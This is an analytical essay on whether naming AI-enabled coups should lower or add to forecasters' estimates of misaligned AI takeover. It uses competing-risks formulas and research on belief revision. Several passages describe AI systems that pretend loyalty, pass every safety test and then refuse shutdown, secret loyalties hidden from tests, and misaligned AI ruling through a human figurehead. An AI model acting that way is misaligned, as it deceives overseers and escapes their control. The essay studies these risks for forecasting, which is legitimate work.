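# Did concern about AI-enabled power grabs lower estimates of AI takeover, or only add to them?

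## What are AI takeover and human power grabs, and when did concern about the second grow?

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence sometimes estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and some of them split that estimate by cause. For years, most of the attention went to the risk that AI systems more capable than people would take power to reach goals nobody meant them to have. Between about 2023 and 2026, many of the same people also began to worry that humans would use AI to take power for themselves.

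Suppose a forecaster gave AI takeover a 20% chance in 2021. In 2025 she reads about AI-enabled coups, finds the case convincing and gives them 10%. She may leave the 20% alone, which raises her total, or she may lower it because she decides that some of what she had counted as takeover was really a coup. Published estimates could have changed in either way, and a lot depends on what each forecaster counted as a takeover and what they counted as a coup.

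### What the terms cover

In an AI takeover, AI systems that nobody controls gain effective power over the world against human intentions. Some writers call this misaligned takeover, where "misaligned" means that a system's goals differ from those its makers intended. For example, a company's AI systems might pass every safety test, spread into factories and armies, and stop obeying once nobody can switch them off.

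In a human power grab, the AI obeys a person or small group, who use it to gain power that others can no longer check. An abrupt, illegal power grab of this kind is called an AI-enabled coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the Oxford research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools uses them to hack his own military's robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

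Power concentration is the wider outcome in which a few people gain nearly all power, whether through a coup or through gradual, legal steps. An interview with Rose Hadshar, one of the coup report's authors, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours includes a version without a coup. In that scenario, elections continue, voters are content because they are getting rich, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people come to believe.

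In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. No human or AI need seize power for this to happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state that is funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, and so has little reason to keep representing them.

Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of AI by people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of an extremist group that uses a leaked biology model to design a lethal virus. An AI-enabled coup also fits this definition, so older breakdowns often class power grabs as misuse.

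The last term, existential catastrophe, means a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, whatever the cause. Extinction is the obvious case, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime that AI keeps running long after its founder has died. Most coups leave most people alive, so they add little to an estimate of extinction risk, but they can add much more to an estimate of the risk of permanent loss of freedom.

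These definitions are hard to apply to a misaligned AI that rules through a human figurehead. Suppose a general overthrows his government using AI systems that are only pretending to be loyal. He signs the decrees they write, and for years the public sees a dictator. Forethought considers something close to this: people might attempt a coup with AI systems whose misalignment they have failed to notice, and the coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seize power themselves. A plotter would make that easier for the systems, because most humans would oppose him and he could not easily use humans to monitor the AI.

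The sensible test is who would win a disagreement. The event was a human power grab if the systems would have shut down on the general's order, and an AI takeover if they would have refused, even if he never gave the order and always believed he was in charge. Outsiders could not apply this test, though, and the forecaster has to apply it in advance. In 2021, when AI takeover was the only category available, she would probably have put the figurehead story there. In 2025 she might well count it as a coup. Her estimate of AI takeover would then fall even though she expected the same events.

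### The idea before 2025

Concern about human power grabs predates its recent surge. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced in May that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for, would make AI risk a major priority that year. His follow-up post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished misuse from accidents. Misuse meant "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" using AI as a tool, with global and possibly permanent effects. An accident meant a highly intelligent system pursuing a problematic goal unchecked, which is roughly what people now call AI takeover.

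So both worries were discussed from the start, but not equally. Karnofsky wrote that misuse should not dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies, and he spent far more of the post on accidents, including the technical research that might prevent them. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely either, which is surprising given what came later, but he thought it was likely enough to matter because of the stakes.

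He also described a third group of risks, from the widespread use of AI without accident or misuse. His main example was job loss from automation. He was inclined to give it less attention because he thought it would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and was less likely to become a global catastrophe.

Two years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named four sources of catastrophic risk. The first was robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders, even in democracies. The second was great-power war, and the third was superhuman AI systems not fully aligned with human values. The fourth was what Dafoe called value erosion from competition, in which everyone repeatedly has to choose between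 what they care about and staying competitive. This anticipates the later idea of gradual disempowerment. Dafoe did not rank the four risks or give odds for any of them, but a forecaster in 2021 could have read a well-known document that listed every category in dispute today.

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in June 2023 for the Center for AI Safety, also listed four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Concentration of power no longer had its own heading and became a subsection of malicious use, next to bioterrorism and propaganda, as the "top-down" kind of misuse. They described how governments frightened of AI-equipped terrorists could overcorrect by building up surveillance and keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few, who would then stay in power for good. The AI race section covered much of what others now call gradual disempowerment,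 including mass unemployment, dependence on AI systems and the eventual displacement of humanity by competition among AIs.

Their paper also says, in a single sentence, that AI would let an ever smaller group control a population without enlisting millions of citizens as willing functionaries. The later literature on coups rests on this idea. A forecaster who split an estimate into these four categories in 2023 would have had no separate category for coups, but might still have given them some probability.

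### Two publications in 2025

Papers devoted to the category began to appear in early 2025. In January, Kulveit and colleagues distinguished their scenario from both deliberate misuse and an abrupt takeover by scheming AI, which in their view had motivated most earlier work on existential risk from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy is mostly humans producing things for other humans. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them. They think this dependence does more than voting to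 keep institutions serving people, and that people underrate it because they have never seen it absent. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people, and firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping the laws and opinions that might have stopped them. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

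This could happen without any AI system plotting it, and even if each system did what its designer wanted. Kulveit and colleagues complain that debate about AI and the economy often focuses on a few people getting too much power and overlooks the possibility that most of it goes to the AI systems. They also allow for a milder version, in which people stay comfortable in absolute terms but their share of influence shrinks. They still regard that as an enormous loss of human potential. Many forecasters would not count it as a catastrophe, so two people could expect the same outcome and report different total probabilities of catastrophe.

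This is close to a direct reply to the view from 2016 that gradual change leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in the scenario runs towards more disempowerment, and that society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. New technology has often provoked mobilisation and conflict, and he expects AI to provoke more, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. The objection seems fair. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why those who resist might lose out to competitors, but a mass movement is different from a firm that loses market share. The objection bears on how likely and how smooth the process would be, and Jedlička still accepts the gradual scenarios as a new class, distinct from sudden takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, an August 2025 taxonomy,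 had already given gradual loss of control its own category, classed as unintentional and as involving many AI systems instead of one.

Forethought published the coup report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on 15 April 2025. It starts from the old observation that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and that those people can refuse. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check. First, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to the office-holder at the top, who has legitimate authority and a strong incentive to insist on obedience, especially in a crisis. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company whose researchers are themselves AI could order them to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones.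 The army could eventually buy systems that are secretly loyal to that person. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion or strategy, because few organisations can afford to build such systems and executives or senior officials may keep the best ones to themselves. One mechanism can also make another easier. For instance, openly loyal AI researchers would be the obvious tool for installing secret loyalties.

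When he announced the report, Davidson called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. This claim is about where effort should go, and it could hold even if coups were much less likely than takeover. Davidson has given a separate probability for coups. 80,000 Hours also published Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration.

Unlike AI takeover, coups have a historical record. Forethought counts over 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, some carried out with only a few battalions. Davidson acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the record comes mostly from countries that were not mature democracies, and the report's central argument is that AI could remove what has protected mature democracies. The record therefore shows that people seize power when they can, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will let them do so in the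 United States.

The forecaster with her 20% may find it hard to work out how the new risk relates to the old one. The risk in the coup report does not depend on AI being misaligned. In the interview, Davidson and his host assumed that the alignment problem had largely been solved, so that AI does what its operator wants, and the danger remained. That suggests the risk exists partly in futures where AI takeover does not happen, which is a reason to add it on top. Yet Davidson also argued that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming, in which an AI hides goals it picked up by accident in training, because someone is working hard to instill a secret loyalty and keep it from showing up in tests. If he is right, anyone who gives real weight to scheming should also take secret loyalties seriously, at least as a technical possibility. Whether anyone would want to install one,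 and get away with it, is a separate question.

The boundary between human power grabs and gradual disempowerment is also unclear. Forethought warns that governments able to tax AI projects may become like oil states, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and are less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same change in public finances, but as a step towards a world in which no humans rule.

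## What would count as reallocation, and what as addition?

Suppose the forecaster from 2021 puts AI takeover at 20%, all other AI catastrophes together at 10%, and no catastrophe at 70%. Her "other" category includes misuse, war and anything she has not thought of. In 2025 she decides to give human power grabs a separate 10%. Because her figures have to sum to 100%, she must take those ten points from one or more of the original three categories.

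| Pattern | Source of the ten points | Takeover (level) | Power grabs | Other | No catastrophe | Total risk | Takeover's share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 20% | not named | 10% | 70% | 30% | 67% |
| Addition | "No catastrophe" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Reallocation | Takeover | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 33% |
| Carving out | "Other" | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 67% |
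| Relabelling | Five from takeover, five from misuse (in "other") | 15% | 10% | 5% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Under addition, she has decided that the world is more dangerous than she thought. Under reallocation, her total stays at 30%, but she now considers takeover half as likely. Carving out doesn't require her to change her mind about the danger, because she had already set aside 10% for causes she had not listed and has now named one of them. Relabelling doesn't require it either, but in that case she already had particular scenarios in mind. Perhaps she used to count a general with disloyal AI systems as a takeover and a dictator with obedient ones as misuse, and now she calls both power grabs.

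The even split in the last row is only an example. If all ten points had come from takeover, relabelling would produce the same figures as reallocation, and nobody could tell them apart without asking what she used to count as a takeover. Only reallocation would mean she expects fewer of the events she worried about in 2021.

Published estimates will rarely match a single row. If she took all ten points from "other", for instance, she would have nothing left for engineered pandemics or war, which she presumably still worries about. She might instead take four points from "other", two from takeover and four from "no catastrophe", which would put takeover at 18% and the total at 34%. Very pessimistic forecasters have less choice. Someone who put takeover at 90% and other catastrophes at 5% has only five points in "no catastrophe", so at least half of a new 10% category has to come from risks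 already on the list.

### Level and share

Under addition, her estimate of takeover stays at 20% while its share of total risk falls from 67% to 50%. A reader who saw only the shares might think she had become less worried about takeover. The share would also be 50% if her takeover estimate had risen to 25% and her total to 50%. If she instead halved every risk on her list, takeover would drop to 10% and its share would not change.

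Which number matters depends on the purpose. A funder who splits a fixed budget in proportion to risk needs takeover's share of total risk, and might reasonably move money away from takeover when power-grab risk is added to the total, even if the takeover estimate stays the same. Someone who wants to know how likely AI systems are to seize power needs the takeover estimate itself, and so does anyone asking whether concern about power grabs lowered it.

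### When one seizure of power prevents another

One seizure of power may prevent another, although the table lets her resize each category freely. A dictator with exclusive control of advanced AI could close the rival projects that might have produced a rogue system, and after an AI takeover there would be no government left to overthrow. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* (Martinuka, von Cube and colleagues, 2023) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the outcome of interest. For the COVID-19 patients in that study, going home alive rules out dying in hospital during that stay.

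Let h1 be the rate of AI takeover, meaning roughly the chance per year in a world where nobody has yet seized power, and let h2 be the same rate for human power grabs. Suppose that both rates are constant, that neither risk affects the rate of the other, and that only the first seizure counts. The chance that nobody has seized power by time t is then exp(−(h1 + h2)t), where exp(x) means the constant e raised to the power x. For an AI takeover to come first at time t, the world must have got that far without a seizure, and a takeover must then happen. The probability of this, per unit of time, is h1 × exp(−(h1 + h2)t). Integrating from 0 to the horizon T gives the chance that an AI takeover happens by T and comes first:

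P1 = h1/(h1 + h2) × (1 − exp(−(h1 + h2)T))

The second factor is the chance that any seizure of power happens by time T, and the fraction is AI takeover's share of that chance. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) gives the same formula for two causes of death.

Suppose takeover would have a 20% chance if power grabs were impossible, and power grabs would have a 10% chance if takeover were impossible. Then exp(−h1T) is 0.8 and exp(−h2T) is 0.9, so h1T is about 0.223 and h2T is about 0.105. The chance that neither happens is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Takeover accounts for 0.223/0.328 of that, or about 19.0%, and power grabs account for the other 9.0% or so. The total is two points lower than the sum of the separate risks, 30%, because both would have happened in 2% of futures (20% of 10%), and only the earlier one counts.

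So the forecaster could lower her estimate of takeover from 20% to 19% after reading about coups, without changing her view of alignment. Even if power grabs always came first, her estimate would fall only to 18%. If she rounds to the nearest five points, she would still report 20% in either case. The effect is much larger for pessimists. Risks that would be 50% and 40% on their own become about 40% and 30% when considered together, so a pessimist's estimate of takeover falls by ten points with the same view of alignment.

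Reducing one risk can also raise the other. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which a treatment halves the rate of death from one disease and has no effect on other causes. More of the treated patients die of something else because more of them survive the disease. Similarly, if alignment research halved the rate of AI takeover in the example, the chance of a power grab would rise from 9.0% to about 9.5%, even though nobody had become more likely to attempt one.

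Constant rates are unrealistic, since neither event is likely until AI becomes very capable, but this matters little because the total is 28% whatever the timing, and the split stays the same if both rates rise and fall together. The assumption that the two risks are independent matters more. Koller and colleagues warn that nobody can test it with data on which event came first, and that the risk from one cause "alone" depends on how the other cause disappears. In their example of a world without lung cancer deaths, deaths from heart disease would stay the same if a new chemotherapy had prevented the cancer deaths, but would fall if people had stopped smoking. Similarly, if alignment research had made AI takeover impossible, would-be dictators would have reliable AI to work with, whereas if a worldwide ban had made it impossible, they would have no advanced AI.

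There are reasons to expect dependence in both directions. Forethought describes takeover and coups as parallel stories that both start with humanity developing superhuman AI. If superhuman AI has a 50% chance of being developed before the horizon, the forecaster's 20% for takeover and 10% for a coup become 40% and 20% in the futures where it is developed, and zero in the others. The two risks then coincide more often than if they were independent, and the total comes to 26%, with takeover at about 18%.

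The stories differ at the next step, where the AI is either misaligned and power-seeking or under the control of a small group. The essay *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* points out that an AI takeover means training for corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept human correction) has failed. A coup, however, needs AI that obeys at least until the plotter has won. If every future contained only obedient systems or only disobedient ones, the overlap would disappear, and 20% and 10% would add up to 30%.

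### Does a coup make AI takeover less likely?

Readers debated this in the comments on Forethought's announcement of its coup report. Forethought had claimed that so few people work on preventing coups that the work is worth doing even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter objected that if a human takeover pre-empts AI takeover by ending the race between developers, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". Someone who thinks AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening, and would destroy nearly all the value of the future, expects to lose about 20% of that value. By that estimate, a human takeover that destroyed 10% of the value but removed the AI risk would be an improvement. As was acknowledged in the discussion, this assumes that human takeovers are just as likely to replace a future with no takeover as one with an AI takeover.

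Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, accepted part of the objection. He would expect much less remaining risk of AI takeover after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. He also thought the coup would be evidence about alignment, since AI systems would have taken over a country on someone's instructions and handed that person the power. But for much the same reason, he rejected the assumption that coups replace futures with and without AI takeover equally. If the AI passed up the chance a plotter gave it to seize power for itself, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely in that future anyway.

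If power grabs always come early and replace other futures in proportion to their probability, the forecaster should take two of her ten points from AI takeover and eight from everything else. If Finnveden is right, she should take less than two from AI takeover.

Someone replying to Finnveden doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower. The international race could stay reckless, and misaligned systems that had taken over the United States through a human because it was convenient might keep using him while they gained more power. The same person also saw a coup as a sign that the world had probably neglected basic alignment work. It would have failed to prevent something almost nobody wants, even though some of the available precautions, such as alignment audits, would also have reduced the risk of AI takeover.

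Finnveden answered that AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is tight. He also accepted some of the objection about the systems that keep using a human, but thought that disagreement was partly about what counts as an AI takeover.

Both sides of this exchange give the forecaster a reason to leave the estimate of AI takeover roughly where it was. Finnveden argues that coups mostly happen in futures that were already fairly safe from takeover, so they would prevent few takeovers. His critic argues that takeover remains a serious danger after a coup. The estimate should fall a lot only if coups tended to happen where a takeover was coming and also prevented it. The point about neglected precautions supports the idea that both risks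 occur in the same futures, where people are careless, but the critic did not think a coup would prevent many takeovers. These arguments come from a comment thread and have no data behind them, but they make the 10% in the reallocation row hard to justify by pre-emption alone.

### Cases that fit two categories

They disagreed about the human figurehead again, this time one kept in place because he is useful in international politics to AI systems that are almost certain to end up in control. If this counts as an AI takeover, Finnveden's argument holds, because the coups left in the human category are those in which the AI really obeyed. If it counts as a human takeover, the argument fails, because an AI takeover is likely to follow. Finnveden noted that the practical implications are the same under either label.

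The published figures would differ, though. Suppose three of the forecaster's ten percentage points for power grabs are cases like this. She could count them as power grabs if she sorts futures by who seizes power first, or as takeover if she sorts by who holds it in the end. Either rule counts each case once if she applies it consistently. But if a survey has separate questions about the chance of an AI takeover and the chance of an AI-enabled coup, she might well include these cases in both answers. Her answers of 20% and 10% would then add to 30%, although the chance that at least one of them happens is 27%.

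The chance of A or B is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both. Nobody can work out total risk from overlapping categories without estimating that overlap. The overlap could also be much bigger than three points. Another comment under Forethought's announcement described a "divide and rule" strategy, in which misaligned AI gains influence by offering greedy humans chances to increase their own power. The commenter believed the conquistadors had done something similar. If most AI takeovers went this way, most would also involve a human power grab.

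### Figures that answer different questions

*Cancer outcomes research*, a guide to measuring the burden of cancer, says that anyone reporting a risk must always specify a time period. Estimates of AI takeover need one too. At a constant rate, a 20% chance of takeover over 25 years becomes a 49% chance over 75 years. A forecaster who said 20% by 2050 and later 49% by 2100 might not have changed her mind.

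Some estimates of AI takeover are conditional on AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before the horizon, and takeover a 40% chance once it arrives, her unconditional estimate of takeover is 20%. If she later decides AGI is coming sooner and raises the 50% to 80%, her unconditional estimate rises to 32%, although she is no more pessimistic about alignment. A change in AGI timing can also hide a reallocation. If she lowers the conditional chance from 40% to 25% at the same time, because she now thinks humans are more likely to be the ones seizing power, her unconditional estimate stays at 20% (25% of 80%).

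The estimates being compared also have to be of the same outcome. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that people's actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether they think a misaligned takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because humans would be disempowered either way. That may be right, but the two views lead to very different estimates of extinction. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the first gives a 2% risk of extinction from takeover and the second gives 18%. Someone who holds the first view could therefore have given 2% for extinction in the past and 20% for disempowerment now without changing their mind.

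Even when the questions match, her estimate of AI takeover may have fallen for some other reason. She might have been impressed by progress in alignment research in the same year that she read about coups. Or one piece of news might affect both risks. One commenter under Forethought's announcement guessed that putting AI development into a single centralised project would increase the risk of a human takeover and reduce the risk from misalignment. If she came to expect such a project, she might raise her estimate for power grabs and lower her estimate for AI takeover, which would look like the reallocation row. But she would have lowered her AI takeover estimate because she expected the world to go differently, and she might have done the same if power grabs had been on her list from the start.

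### Rules for comparing estimates

1. The same person or group should have given both estimates. Two people who gave different figures in 2021 and 2025 may have disagreed all along.
2. Both estimates should use the same horizon, the same condition on AGI and the same outcome, unless the forecaster also gave the figures needed to convert one into the other.
3. The comparison should use levels. A share is usable only with the total, which turns it back into a level.
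4. Takeover should cover the same cases at both dates. If AI rule behind a human figurehead has moved to another category, that part of the change is relabelling.
5. Categories can be summed only if they exclude each other or the forecaster has estimated the overlap.
6. A fall that competition between the risks could explain is no evidence of a changed view about alignment. With risks of 20% and 10%, that means one or two points, but with 50% and 40% it means at least ten.
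7. A larger fall counts as reallocation only if something connects it to the new category, preferably the forecaster's own explanation.
8. An unchanged takeover level counts as addition only if the total has risen. If the total has stayed the same, the new category's points came from "other" or from another risk already on the list.

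## How should an estimate change when a new category is named, and how do people change it?

The forecaster already had an "other" category when she read about coups. The philosopher Abner Shimony called the general version of this category the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the hypotheses stated so far is true. If her catch-all already included coups, naming them only moves their probability into a separate category, and her 20% for AI takeover shouldn't change.

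A catch-all category is hard to estimate because nobody knows what is in it. Suppose a company catches one of its models lying to the people testing it. A forecaster can update her estimate of AI takeover by asking how likely that lie would be if a takeover were coming, but she can't ask how likely it would be if the world were heading for something she has never thought of. She also has no obvious way to decide how much probability to give the catch-all, and many people who give estimates don't include one.

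### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose that in 2021 she had considered only two outcomes, AI takeover at 20% and no catastrophe at 80%. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, applies when a person learns that something she had already considered is true, so it can't tell her how to add a third outcome. She was certain that one of her two outcomes would happen, which gave anything else a probability of zero, and under this rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

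*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for this situation. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones stay fixed. If the new possibility gets probability n, she multiplies each old probability by 1 − n. For example, suppose she had given takeover 20% and no catastrophe 80%, and now gives power grabs 10%. Takeover falls to 18% and no catastrophe to 72%, which is still four times as likely. If she later ruled out power grabs, conditionalisation would give takeover 18/90, which is 20% again. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because adding a possibility this way reverses the ordinary update that would rule it out.

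Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, including one that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which other options are available. In a follow-up paper, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's complaint that, under consumer theory, a complete map of a shopper's old preferences can't be used to learn anything about the new ones when a new product arrives. Lancaster thought this made the theory remarkably empty. A theory of belief that allowed everything to change whenever someone had a new idea would be open to the same complaint.

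The rule determines how much each existing category shrinks, but she still has to estimate n, the probability of power grabs. The rule does limit how far takeover can fall. Her estimate would drop from 20% to 10% by this route only if she gave power grabs a probability of 50%. With her fuller 2021 list of 20% takeover, 10% other and 70% no catastrophe, a new 10% for power grabs leaves 18%, 9% and 63%, and her total risk rises from 30% to 37%. Most of the new 10% therefore adds to total risk, and only two percentage points come from takeover. The competing-risks argument, in which power grabs replaced other futures in proportion to their probability, lowered takeover by the same two points. Anyone who accepts both arguments should subtract those points only once, because both describe the same futures moving to the new category.

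Whether her list already covered power grabs depends on what she meant by "no catastrophe". If she meant only that AI systems would not seize power, the 80% already included a coup. Naming coups then just splits that category, and her takeover estimate should stay at 20%. If she meant that people would go on living in freedom, a coup was in neither category and the ratio rule applies. Few forecasters say which they meant, but the two meanings lead to takeover estimates only two points apart.

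In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and infer from their choices how likely they think such a discovery is. This is close to having a catch-all category for unnamed possibilities. Someone who had watched the list of AI risks grow for a decade would have good reason to reserve some probability for risks not yet named, and could move some of it to power grabs when that category was added.

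### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

The ratio rule gives conflicting answers when two descriptions that used to refer to the same event no longer do. In 2021 the forecaster might have used "AI takeover" and "a seizure of power involving advanced AI" interchangeably, with both at 20% and no seizure at 80%. Then she hears about coups and gives them 10%. Keeping takeover at a quarter of "no seizure" gives 18% and 72%, as before. The rule also requires "a seizure of power involving advanced AI" to stay at a quarter of "no seizure", or 18%, but that description now covers both takeovers and coups, which total 28%. She can keep both ratios only if she gives coups no probability.

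The philosopher Anna Mahtani published counterexamples with this structure in 2021. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that they show a step is missing. A person has to work out how her old possibilities fit into the new, larger set before she can use a rule like Karni and Vierø's to spread her probabilities over it. This seems right, and for the forecaster the first step matters more. If her 20% was really for any seizure of power, it now has to cover coups as well, and her estimate for takeover might drop to 15% or lower without any change of mind. If it was only for seizures by AI systems, her estimate drops by two points at most.

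Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* raises a more basic objection. It asks whether the Bayesian maxim that learning should change only the beliefs it directly affects also applies to new ideas. In the summary of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson gave their answer: fixed ratios are not right in general, the arguments for them are not compelling, and a more restricted principle should replace them. Becoming aware of a new possibility is sometimes evidence about the old ones.

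Secret loyalties could work this way. To take the idea seriously, the forecaster has to imagine a hidden goal that survives every safety test, a possibility she may never have thought hard about. If she decides it could happen, then a goal that a system picked up by accident might survive the tests too, and takeover becomes more likely relative to no catastrophe. If the ratio moves from 1:4 to 1:3 and she gives power grabs 10%, her takeover estimate rises to 22.5%, with 67.5% for no catastrophe. Another forecaster might focus more on the fact that a coup needs AI that obeys its plotter, and decide that obedient AI is more realistic than they had assumed. At a ratio of 1:5, their takeover estimate falls to 15%.

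A defender of fixed ratios can answer that someone who reads a report on coups both becomes aware of a possibility and learns facts. The ratio rule covers the new possibility, and ordinary updating covers the facts. This answer works well for a fact such as the number of coups since 1950, but less well for secret loyalties, where the idea changes her mind without any new facts.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the rule in a different way by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. If hearing about coups convinced the forecaster that half of her takeover scenarios were impossible, the remaining 10% and the 80% would keep their ratio, power grabs would get the other 10%, and her takeover estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. A reallocation that large can be rational, but she would need a reason to drop those scenarios, and the idea of a coup alone doesn't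 give her one.

### Cars that won't start

In experiments, people change their figures far more than the ratio rule would suggest for a minor new danger. The classic case is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible failures of a system into branches, and the one in this study was for a car that fails to start. One group of students saw the full tree, with six named branches and "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, and asked them to divide 100 delayed trips among the causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the averages.

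| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The people with the short tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", the share the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and "other" combined, but they put 14%. People whose tree lacked the other three branches instead should have put 61.1% there, but they put 22.7%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did only slightly better, putting 21.5% where the full tree implied 44.1%, though there were just 29 of them across both groups.

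These comparisons are between groups of people, and neither column uses repair records, so they show that the two groups can't both be right but not which one was closer. The longer list may not give the better answer. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They mention the scientists who raised remote risks from recombinant DNA in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because the scarier scenarios got the most publicity and people forgot that they were hypothetical.

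The table, read from right to left, resembles what happened to AI forecasters between 2021 and 2025. The named causes lose between 34% and 39% of their share when the three new branches appear. This is very close to what reverse Bayesianism implies, since the new branches together take 39%. But the short tree already had a catch-all for the causes in the new branches, so the shares for battery, fuel and engine shouldn't have changed. The match may be partly luck, because in the other student comparison ignition lost more than half its share and mischief less than a third.

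The students were dividing up delays that had already happened, so their answers correspond to takeover's share of total risk, not its level. The second experiment is more useful for levels. People who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. If forecasters behave the same way, naming power grabs will raise their estimate of total risk and cut takeover's share of it. Whether their estimate of takeover rises or falls depends on which effect is bigger.

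*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the "all other" category: availability, ambiguity and credibility. A forecaster estimating AI risk in 2021 may not have thought of coups (availability). She may have thought of them but, unsure where they belonged, counted them under a named heading such as takeover (ambiguity). Or she may have trusted that the list included everything important (credibility). If the explanation is ambiguity, a later fall in her takeover estimate would be relabelling. If it is availability or credibility, she had not given coups enough probability under any heading.

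### Support theory

Psychologists later built a general account of these results. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the mathematics. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

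P(A, B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

The key assumption is that a description of an event has at least as much support when it lists the event's parts as when it names only the whole. Listing the parts, which Koehler and colleagues call "unpacking", may remind people of parts they had overlooked or make those parts more vivid.

Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 3 for our forecaster and "no catastrophe" has 7, so she puts the total risk at 30%. If someone then describes the catastrophe as a takeover, a coup, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster, its support might rise to 4, which would raise her total to 4/11, or 36%. This rise in total risk is the theory's main prediction about a new category. But the theory also predicts a lower figure for takeover if the added details describe the alternative to takeover. With a support of 2 for takeover and 8 for "anything else", she puts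 takeover at 20%. If someone spells out the coups, the wars and the futures where everything goes well, the support for "anything else" might rise to 9, which would lower takeover to 18%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found much bigger effects among doctors. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the possibilities it covered got a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. By subtraction, ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%, so the doctors did not keep the ratio between the two diagnoses the same.

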